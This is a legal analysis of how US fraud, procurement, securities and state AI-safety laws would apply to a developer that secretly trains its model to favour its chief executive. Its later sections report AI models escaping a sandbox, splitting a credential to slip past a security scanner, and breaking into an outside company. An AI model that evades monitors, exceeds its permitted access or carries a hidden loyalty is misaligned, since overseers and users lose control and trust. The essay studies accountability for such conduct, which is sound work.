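Implied certification matters most for a developer that keeps quiet. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that most of the staff who had treated her lacked the proper licences. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific types of therapy and staff. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these bills were half-truths, because anyone reading them would have assumed that the staff were properly qualified. The Court approved implied certification at least where a claim includes specific statements about the goods or services and the contractor's silence about its breach of a material requirement makes those statements misleading.

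Lower courts disagree about how strictly to apply the first condition. An invoice for "500 annual licences, large language model" gives very little information about the model. The Ninth Circuit generally expects a more specific representation, but the Fourth Circuit was more lenient in *United States v. Triple Canopy*. The company had supplied guards for an airbase in Iraq who could not pass a marksmanship test, and the government alleged that its staff had falsified the guards' scores. Its invoices merely listed the guards. The court thought this was misleading enough because anyone reading a bill for guards would conclude that they met the job's basic requirements.

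A model that secretly favours one bidder is somewhat like the guards in Triple Canopy who couldn't shoot. Each looks like what the agency ordered, and the defect appears only when something important depends on the model or the guard. But Triple Canopy's contract expressly required marksmanship. The government would need a comparable requirement in the developer's contract, because an implied certification claim depends on a breach.

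In Version B, the government could argue that the words "works for the user" induced the contract. The developer would again call them puffery. That defense would be weaker if the phrase appeared in a written answer to an agency's question about conflicts of interest, where any reasonable official would expect a factual answer.

### What the developer believed

*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned pharmacies that had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to government health programmes. Whistleblowers alleged that the pharmacies reported high prices while charging many cash customers much less. The pharmacies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was no defence if they had believed their reports were false. The test is what the defendant thought at the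 time, so an interpretation its lawyers devise later doesn't help.

This matters for AI because the contracts use words like "objectivity" and "reasonable efforts", which a developer could interpret in its own favor. If the developer's internal messages showed that its staff thought the training broke the contract, it could not use that ambiguity as a defense.

The question is harder when different people know different things. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company (SAIC) for technical help with rules on recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose, but it had ties to businesses that stood to gain from the rules. A jury found SAIC liable. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial partly because the judge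 had let jurors combine what various employees knew, even if no single employee knew that the claims were false.

That ruling might help an AI developer if its engineers knew about the training and only its contracts staff knew what it had promised the agency. It would help much less if the chief executive knew both. The company could argue, as in a securities case, that his knowledge was not its own, but that argument is probably harder to make if the company has kept the agency's money. The government could also sue the chief executive personally for causing his innocent staff to submit false claims.

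If the loyalty had arisen by accident, probably only the invoices that the developer sent after discovering it could be knowingly false.

### The executive order and the OMB memo

The government's main rules on buying AI are about political slant. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

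The truth-seeking principle fits the test case better than the neutrality principle, because a comparison of bids that favours the chief executive's company is not objective, whatever the reason. The neutrality principle covers intentional and invisible bias that is partisan or ideological, and a chief executive's wish to win contracts is neither. The neutrality principle would apply if the model protected his political allies.

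The order binds agencies and affects developers only through their contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to write those contracts. OMB oversees federal agencies for the president. Agencies must include terms on the two principles in any new order they place for a large language model. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and no later than when they next use an option to extend one. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB renews it.

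Vought also tells agencies to request certain documents from every seller of a large language model, including a model, system or data card, which he describes as outlining all the essential information about the product. Such cards often summarise how the developer trained the model and what risks it found. This makes Version C difficult to sustain with federal customers. Even if the developer advertises only price, speed and languages, it tells a half-truth in writing if it gives an agency a card that describes the training but omits the part that taught the model to favour the chief executive.

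Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty, but it produces statements that could later support a fraud claim, whereas an old, unamended contract may contain nothing to support one.

### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use. In 2026 it wrote three drafts of an AI clause, which differ a good deal on bias.

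GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have required contractors to supply documentation of known biases on request, "including commercial, political, or personal considerations" and corrupt interests. This describes the loyalty in the test case almost exactly. If an agency asked the developer for the same information, the developer would either disclose the loyalty or make a false statement.

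GSA published a revised proposal in June. It barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Neither the revised draft nor the earlier one is currently binding.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it replaced the detailed duties about bias with a single obligation for the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when a user asks for facts or analysis. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington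 University. She thought the change showed how unworkable the earlier requirement was, both technically and contractually.

The new wording protects honest developers who try to make a model objective and fail. It gives much less protection to the developer in the test case, which trained its model to be less objective on one subject. A court is unlikely to call that a reasonable effort at objectivity. But the clause covers only "factual information or analysis", so the developer could argue that it did not apply if the loyalty affected only computer code or the tone of a draft letter.

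Some of the clause's other duties could also matter:

- FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes a duty to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases a model's bias. This would cover a loyalty that arrived in an update, but perhaps not one that was there from the start.
- MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must give notice within 72 hours of learning that they have materially violated the clause. A developer that kept sending invoices instead would find it hard to claim that it had merely been silent.
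- Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model at the request of a foreign government. That would matter a great deal if the beneficiary were a state, but in the test case he is the developer's own chief executive.

The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a policy that lasts until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. A developer that signs a contract containing the clause is still bound by it, as by any other term.

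The GSA's AI contracting clause will be missing from many purchases. It applies only when the language model is a material feature of the product the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, so their contracts may contain none of these terms.

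### Defence contracts and ordinary terms

Much less is public about what the Defense Department requires. Tillipman told FedScoop in March that many of the department's AI terms had not been published (*GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts and to develop benchmarks for the objectivity of models. The "any lawful use" language limits a developer's power to restrict what the military does with a model, which has little to do with loyalty. The benchmarks would be more useful if the department made them a contract requirement.

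An older defence clause comes close to covering hidden loyalties. It requires contractors to reduce "supply chain risk" for certain national security systems, and the definition includes the risk that an adversary will "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A hidden loyalty is plainly an unwanted function, but most readers would take "adversary" to mean a hostile state or a saboteur, not the head of the company that won the contract.

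Ordinary purchasing terms cover nearly everything, but only in general language. The government's standard clause for commercial products, FAR 52.212-4, has long required contractors to deliver only items that conform to the contract, and to warrant that the items are fit for the purpose it describes. An agency that bought a model to help compare bids could argue that a model that secretly favoured one bidder was unfit for that purpose. But if the contract described only a general office assistant, the developer could argue that the model met that description.

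Security terms would help if the loyalty also exposed government data or weakened the agency's software. The loyalty in the test case does neither.

### Would agencies have stopped paying?

Besides identifying a broken term, a plaintiff must prove that the violation was material, and *Escobar* made that hard to prove. The Court said that the False Claims Act is not an all-purpose antifraud law or a way to punish ordinary breaches of contract. A violation is not material merely because the government could have refused payment had it known the truth. The Court gave the example of a health provider whose contract requires it to use American-made staplers. If the provider billed for its services while using foreign staplers, it would have broken the contract, but it would be absurd to treat every bill as fraud.

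A court would probably give some weight to a contract that labels a requirement material, but the label does not decide the matter. Vought tells agencies to identify their AI requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", and Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) warns that this phrase could expose contractors to liability under the Act for every non-compliant invoice. But the developer's lawyers would point to the rest of Vought's sentence, which says the label is meant to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. They would argue that the government therefore expected to ask for a correction and keep paying in the meantime.

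Courts also consider whether the breach affects an essential part of the bargain. The government's argument seems strong for a model that advises officials on contracts, investigations or regulation, because impartial advice is most of what the government is paying for. The argument is weaker for a model that an agency uses to translate leaflets.

An agency's response when it learns the truth may matter more than any of this. Under *Escobar*, if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material. Trinity Industries had changed the design of a highway guardrail part without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A jury found against the company, resulting in a $663 million judgment. But the agency had heard the allegations before the trial and confirmed that states could still use federal money to buy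 the part. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the entire judgment.

An agency that discovered a hidden loyalty in a model used daily by thousands of officials might similarly keep paying for several months because it had no replacement ready. *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017) offers some help to a plaintiff in that situation. Gilead had allegedly made HIV drugs with ingredients from an unapproved factory, and the government kept paying for the drugs after it found out. The Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss the case, partly because Gilead had stopped using those ingredients by then. If the developer removed the loyalty after a newspaper exposed it, later payments would likewise be weak evidence of whether the government would have paid for the model with the loyalty in place.

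The developer could look for evidence in how agencies have treated other models. On 14 July 2025, days after users found Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions, the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. The developer's lawyer would say that the government knew a model might defer to its owner and bought it anyway. A government lawyer could reply that Grok did this openly and apparently by accident, and that agencies do stop using models when they object strongly enough. FedScoop reported that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on military use led to a governmentwide ban on the company.

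A loyalty that favours somebody inside the government adds a further complication. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has little incentive to look for loyalties to its own officials. If such an official had approved the payments, the developer might claim that the government knew about the loyalty all along. A court would surely be reluctant to treat the knowledge of an official who was part of the scheme as the government's knowledge, but the claim could still make the case slower and messier.

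### Cisco and Illumina

The closest cases involve products that worked but had security weaknesses the seller had not disclosed.

Cisco sold video surveillance software to federal and state agencies. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for one of its partners in Denmark, told Cisco that an intruder could use flaws in the software to take control of a customer's system. His lawsuit alleged that Cisco kept selling it for years without fixing the flaws or warning buyers. In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million, most of it to states. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had broken into a customer's system.

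Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold machines with vulnerable software to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department said that Illumina had neglected security in designing the product and had falsely represented that its software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The department maintained that the claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred.

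That last point would help against the test-case developer, because the government could argue that the developer's claims were false from the first invoice, before the model had favoured anyone. The government would also have a better case than it had against Illumina in one respect, because training a model to favour the chief executive would be deliberate. Weaknesses in software usually result from carelessness, and companies can disagree in good faith about how much security is enough.

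But both companies settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the weaknesses were material. Illumina had also allegedly made specific claims about recognised standards, so its case is closer to Version A than to Version C. Both sums were small for companies of that size. About $4.3 million of Illumina's payment was restitution, so it paid a little over twice the government's stated loss, although the Act allows three times that loss.

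### How much has the government lost?

A company that violates the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Congress raised the multiplier from two to three in 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2011). The statute's text on GovInfo sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. The Justice Department's 2025 adjustment raised that range to between $14,308 and $28,619.

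The government's loss is hard to measure when a model works well but is disloyal. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a supplier had put false quality marks on electronic tubes for army radios. The Supreme Court measured the loss as the difference between what the tubes would have been worth if they had met the specification and what they were actually worth. For a model, the loss would be the difference in value between an honest version and the disloyal one.

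The developer would say that if the loyalty affected one conversation in a thousand, an agency received 99.9% of what it paid for. The government has good grounds to reply that market value depends on what an informed buyer would pay. If a rival sold an equally capable model without the loyalty at the same price, hardly any agency would choose the disloyal one, so its market value might be far below its usefulness. If disclosed, the loyalty would probably make the model worthless for comparing bids.

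*SAIC* is the most helpful case on this point, because the company had also supplied useful work while hiding a conflict of interest. The trial judge told jurors to treat the work as having no value in calculating damages, and they awarded nearly $2 million before tripling. The D.C. Circuit held that this instruction was wrong. The government could recover everything it had paid if it proved that the conflict made the work worthless, but otherwise the jury had to subtract the work's value from that amount. Courts have sometimes been more generous to the government. In a 2009 case about research grants that a company had won with false applications, the Fifth Circuit let the government recover the full amount because the government had received nothing tangible in return.

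The government's largest cost might fall outside the False Claims Act's damages formula. An agency that discovered the loyalty would have to replace the model and recheck every decision it had played a part in. In *United States v. Aerodex* (1972), a supplier had passed off the wrong bearings for navy aircraft engines. The appeals court refused to multiply the cost of removing them under the Act, but let the government recover that cost for breach of warranty.

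The two kinds of purchase that the government has made give very different results. In August 2025, GSA signed agreements under its OneGov programme for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four AI companies capped spending at $200 million each, but actual spending can be much lower. When the department announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it had committed only about $2 million.

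The table applies the formula to both, with invented losses and numbers of invoices.

| Sale | Paid | Assumed loss | Three times the loss | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneGov: 20 agencies, one $1 invoice each | $20 | $20 (all of it) | $60 | $286,160 to $572,380 | $286,220 to $572,440 |
| Defence: 2 invoices | $2 million | $200,000 (10%) | $600,000 | $28,616 to $57,238 | $628,616 to $657,238 |
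| Defence: 24 invoices, full ceiling | $200 million | $20 million (10%) | $60 million | $343,392 to $686,856 | about $60.3 million to $60.7 million |
| Defence: 24 invoices, full ceiling | $200 million | $200 million (all of it) | $600 million | $343,392 to $686,856 | about $600.3 million to $600.7 million |

Penalties make up almost all of the OneGov total. A developer would argue that half a million dollars for a $20 loss is an excessive fine, which the Constitution forbids, but it might well lose. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit upheld penalties of $1.177 million against a medical practice whose 214 false claims had cost the government $755.54. A developer that sold through a reseller could face fewer penalties. In *Bornstein*, the main contractor had sent the government 35 invoices that included the bad tubes, but the Supreme Court held the supplier liable for only three penalties because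 it had made three shipments.

The government might also argue that its loss on a OneGov sale was more than $1. *Bornstein* compares market values, and a year of an honest model for a whole agency is worth far more than $1. If it was worth $10 million and the hidden loyalty cut that by a fifth, the difference would be $2 million. But the Act multiplies the damages that the government "sustains", and a judge may doubt that the government lost $2 million on something it bought for $1.

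An agency that first bought the model at a very low price might also renew at a commercial price after its staff had spent a year getting used to it. If the original denial still influenced that decision, the government could seek triple damages on the new payments. But a chief executive who wanted influence over officials could get it very cheaply by selling the model for a dollar. Even the largest OneGov figure in the table would be small for a major AI developer, which might worry more about the government suspending it from new contracts.

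### Criminal charges

Prosecutors have several criminal laws that cover much the same conduct, but they have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The major fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1031, carries up to ten years in prison for a scheme to defraud the United States in a contract worth at least $1 million, so it could apply to a large defence agreement but not to a $1 sale. The false statements statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, has no minimum contract value. A chief executive who knowingly and wilfully signed a false denial for a federal agency could face up to five years in prison under it. It also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, usually when the defendant had a legal duty to disclose that fact. The notice requirements in the GSA clause might create that duty.

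Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and a recent decision makes the charge easier to apply to a model that works well. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business only passed along paperwork. The contractor did the painting properly and argued that the state had received what it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money under a contract can be guilty of fraud even if he never meant to cause a financial loss.

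The developer in Version A could therefore not defend itself by showing that the agency got good value. It could still dispute materiality, which the Court described as a demanding requirement. Prosecutors would also need to connect the lie to the money. That is straightforward for a $200 million agreement, but it would be harder if the company had charged a dollar and the chief executive had wanted only influence.

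## Do these laws reach a model kept for use inside the company?

These laws reach such a model only indirectly, because a developer that keeps a model purely for its own use doesn't advertise or sell it. To bring a case, a lawyer would need to find a misleading statement by the developer about its unreleased models, or a duty to report them. California has created such a duty, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. But both states wrote their laws with catastrophes in mind, and a model could secretly serve an executive for years without causing a catastrophe.

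### Why outsiders know so little

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model deployed internally, unlike a prototype, is already doing useful work. It may also have fewer restrictions than the version customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and may let these models read and rewrite private code and start training runs.

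Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine a model once it is on sale, but not one that the company uses only internally. Regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their protocols before testing begins.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Apollo worries that a misaligned model could corrupt a developer's research, and that a few people could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing. In a footnote, it raises the possibility that an insider tampers with a model so that its successors stay loyal to him, which is very close to the test case. If the company later sold one of those successors, the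 laws on deceiving buyers would apply to that sale. Until then, the model mostly deceives the company's own staff and directors, who haven't bought anything.

### Safety frameworks as statements

The most likely source of a misleading statement is a safety framework, a public document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Developers used to write little in these documents about in-house use. METR, which tests AI models, criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for concentrating on tests before public release. It thought this approach suited products like cars, where the main danger is to the consumer.

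OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to cover some agents it uses only internally, and to require safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability. That is a promise, although OpenAI decides which agents and models qualify. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it was extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This is closer to an intention, since it was still expanding the practice.

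Some of what developers say is opinion about the future. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they believe "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A developer could hardly reconcile that statement with a secret model loyal to one man, but because it is an opinion, a plaintiff would probably have to show that Altman and Pachocki didn't believe it.

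None of these statements commits a developer to announcing that an in-house model exists, so a developer could follow its framework and still keep the model secret.

### What customers hear

If the developer said nothing about its unreleased models, the FTC would have a very weak deception case. Buyers know that technology companies have better products in development, so silence about those products would probably not mislead anyone.

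A claim about the company's strongest model could change that, depending on its wording. Most people would take "our most capable model" on a pricing page to mean the most capable one they can buy. "You get the same model our own engineers use" is much more definite. That claim would be false if the engineers had a stronger model, and the difference would probably matter to a firm paying extra to keep up with its competitors.

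The FTC could also challenge a false statement in a safety framework, much as it challenges companies that break promises in their privacy policies. It would first have to show that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. Because California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, a developer could borrow Szóka and colleagues' argument about statements companies make under government pressure. A bank might well care whether the developer tests the in-house models that can read the bank's records. It would be harder to show that someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays chose it because of a safety framework.

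### When an in-house model harms outsiders

Unfairness under the FTC Act requires an injury but doesn't require a misleading statement, and a model can injure people without being sold. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that ran partly on an unreleased model. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

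Fifteen state attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection statutes (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records on the unreleased model and to stop the internal evaluations in which it prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. They relied on the danger to their residents and did not identify a misleading statement or a deceived customer.

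California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges a public nuisance and cites a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. When Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI earlier, he said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models "either during model testing and development" or after release (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

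An OpenAI spokesman responded to the subpoena by saying the company looked forward to giving the state information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

If California wins, developers could be liable under a state consumer law for how they handle models they have never sold. That would be a big step, but it might not help much with a hidden loyalty, because an unfairness case would still need a victim. Hugging Face noticed a break-in and reported it to the FBI, but a model that gives its developer's chief executive better advice than his rivals get leaves no comparable victim.

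### What investors hear

News of a secret model could raise the developer's share price. If shares rose from $50 to $80 when the developer revealed a model far ahead of its competitors', someone who sold the day before would have missed a gain of $30 a share, much like the shareholders in *Basic* who sold while their company was denying merger talks. That seller could have a good claim if the developer had denied having anything stronger than its public models.

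She would probably lose if the company had made no denial and told no half-truth. *Macquarie* bars private suits over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5(b), and companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to reveal their research. But the chief executive could not safely buy shares at $50 while he knew about the model, because insider trading law covers secret good news as well as bad.

Statements about risk are a more promising basis for a case. "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before our staff use it" is a factual claim that company records could disprove. The SEC could rely on the claim even if it appeared only in a safety framework, just as the agency relied on the website statement in *SolarWinds*. The case would be weaker if the developer had said only that it takes a responsible approach to internal use.

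A developer might also warn investors that an unreleased model could get around its controls, when in fact one already had. The Ninth Circuit has allowed suits over warnings that present a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In a public offering, a serious fault in an in-house model could be a material risk that the registration statement must describe, especially if the model wrote most of the company's code and chose its experiments.

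### What federal agencies hear

The False Claims Act is the hardest of the three laws to apply. If a developer bills an agency for its public chatbot and describes that chatbot honestly, keeping a different model for internal use doesn't make the bill false.

One exception is a contract for services. If the developer used its in-house model to analyse documents for an agency and billed for the results, the model would be part of what the government paid for. GSA's AI clause and any contract terms on accuracy, conflicts of interest or approved software might then cover the model.

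Alternatively, an agency's contract could require the developer to disclose the most capable model it runs and to report any serious incident involving that model. A developer that hid the model and kept sending invoices would be in breach, and the government could argue implied certification. The government would still have to show that the breach was material under *Escobar*, which could depend on the agency. The Defense Department might stop paying a supplier that concealed a powerful system from it, but an agency that uses the chatbot to answer letters probably wouldn't.

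The false statements statute covers lies to federal officials about matters within their authority. An executive who knowingly denied the model's existence in answer to an official inquiry could therefore face charges, even if his company had never sold the government anything.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

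Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so a model kept in-house doesn't require one. But the law also requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders.

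The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public won't see these summaries, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a late change to the bill removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

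SB 53 has its own ban on deception, which bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars a large developer from making such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The state doesn't have to show that there was a customer, an investor or a sale. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

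New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is now very similar to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its penalties to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table uses AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

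| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state accepts |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
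| Registration | None | Developers must name a contact and their largest owners |

New York's Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A chatbot sold to the public easily meets that condition. A developer could keep an in-house model outside the Act by training it elsewhere and giving no one in New York access.

Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively" or can independently verify what developers report. Employees might still provide the information. California protects staff who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, and if a report accuses an officer, the company need not share it with that officer. This would help if the suspect is the chief executive, but the engineer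 who trained the model might not count as someone who assesses safety risks.

No federal statute appears to impose similar duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal evaluation programme, but Kwon and Casper note that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system. CBS News reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. It also reports that the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him in September 2026, in which they committed to "robust internal controls". A signatory with no controls might have misled its investors, but "robust" is vague enough that most companies could argue their controls qualify.

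### The first dispute under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

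OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" a model's ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

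The model was publicly available, so outsiders could compare it with the framework and complain within days. Nobody could have done that for an in-house model. OpenAI's answer also shows how a developer might defend itself in such a case. OpenAI wrote the framework and interprets it, and the good-faith exception may protect a reasonable interpretation. The exception would help a developer less if its internal messages showed that its staff had read the rule the other way.

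### OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described problems with a model that it had been using only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. The public already knew about the model, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in mathematics.

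In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, it searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later so that the scanner wouldn't detect it.

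OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post. It did not date the incidents or the pause, and it cited no legal duty to report them.

OpenAI probably had no duty to tell the public. SB 53 does require a confidential report to the state when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hiding a credential from a scanner looks like a deceptive technique, although the model told its user what it was doing. Posting an early result on GitHub is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI may also have covered the incidents in a confidential quarterly summary.

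The post gave the public far more information than the law seems to have required. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since it restored access, which is a factual claim about a model that nobody could buy. If a developer made such a claim knowing it was false, California could use SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and investors might also sue. A developer could avoid that risk by publishing nothing, so SB 53 leaves developers a reason to disclose less, even though it is a transparency law.

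### The stronger model in the test case

The developer in the test case tells no one outside the company about its stronger model. Suppose this model favours the chief executive too, and he uses it to plan acquisitions and prepare papers for his directors.

In Version A, the developer denies that "the model" has any secret allegiance. Customers would take this to mean the model they are buying, so the denial may not cover the in-house one. If the developer had written "our models", the denial would cover both. Investors would have the better claim in that case, because the in-house model affects how the company is run, whereas a customer may never have contact with it. In Version B, "works for the user" describes the product on sale. In Version C, the developer makes no statement, and only a public offering or a specific reporting duty is likely to support a claim.

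SB 53 would give the state more grounds for a case against a large enough developer, which would have to publish a framework that covers internal use and could not lie about following it. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk fits a loyal model poorly. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A model that does what the chief executive wants has a human supervisor. Its other users have lost some control over it, but biased board papers are very unlikely to cause harm on the scale the definition requires.

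The developer could therefore send the state an accurate summary of catastrophic risk that left out the loyalty. Hiding the whole model would be harder to do lawfully. Suppose the developer omitted an assessment of the model from four quarterly summaries and falsely announced that it was following its framework. If a court counted five violations, the maximum penalty would be $5 million in California and, assuming the Act covered the model, $13 million in New York. The combined $18 million is 3.6% of the lowest annual revenue at which these penalties apply, and a chief executive who valued a secret advantage over his competitors and his own board might be willing to pay that.

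## How could anyone prove the loyalty and who put it there?

A plaintiff may have to prove up to three things: that the model favours the chief executive, that somebody trained it to, and that the company knew. The FTC could win a deception case on the model's behaviour alone. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 and the government suing under the False Claims Act must also prove a guilty state of mind, which would probably require internal messages, training records or a witness. Investors have the hardest task, because they must point to strong signs of that state of mind before a court will let them ask the developer for its documents.

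### What each law requires

| Law | Does the model favour him? | Did someone train it to? | Did the company know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Must be proved, unless the developer had no reasonable basis for its denial | Matters only if the claim was about training, or under the FTC's 2026 draft | Irrelevant |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Must be proved, along with injury to consumers | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
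| Rule 10b-5 | Must be proved | Not strictly required, but strong evidence of scienter | Must be proved, though most courts accept recklessness |
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Must be proved | Irrelevant | Irrelevant in a suit against the company |
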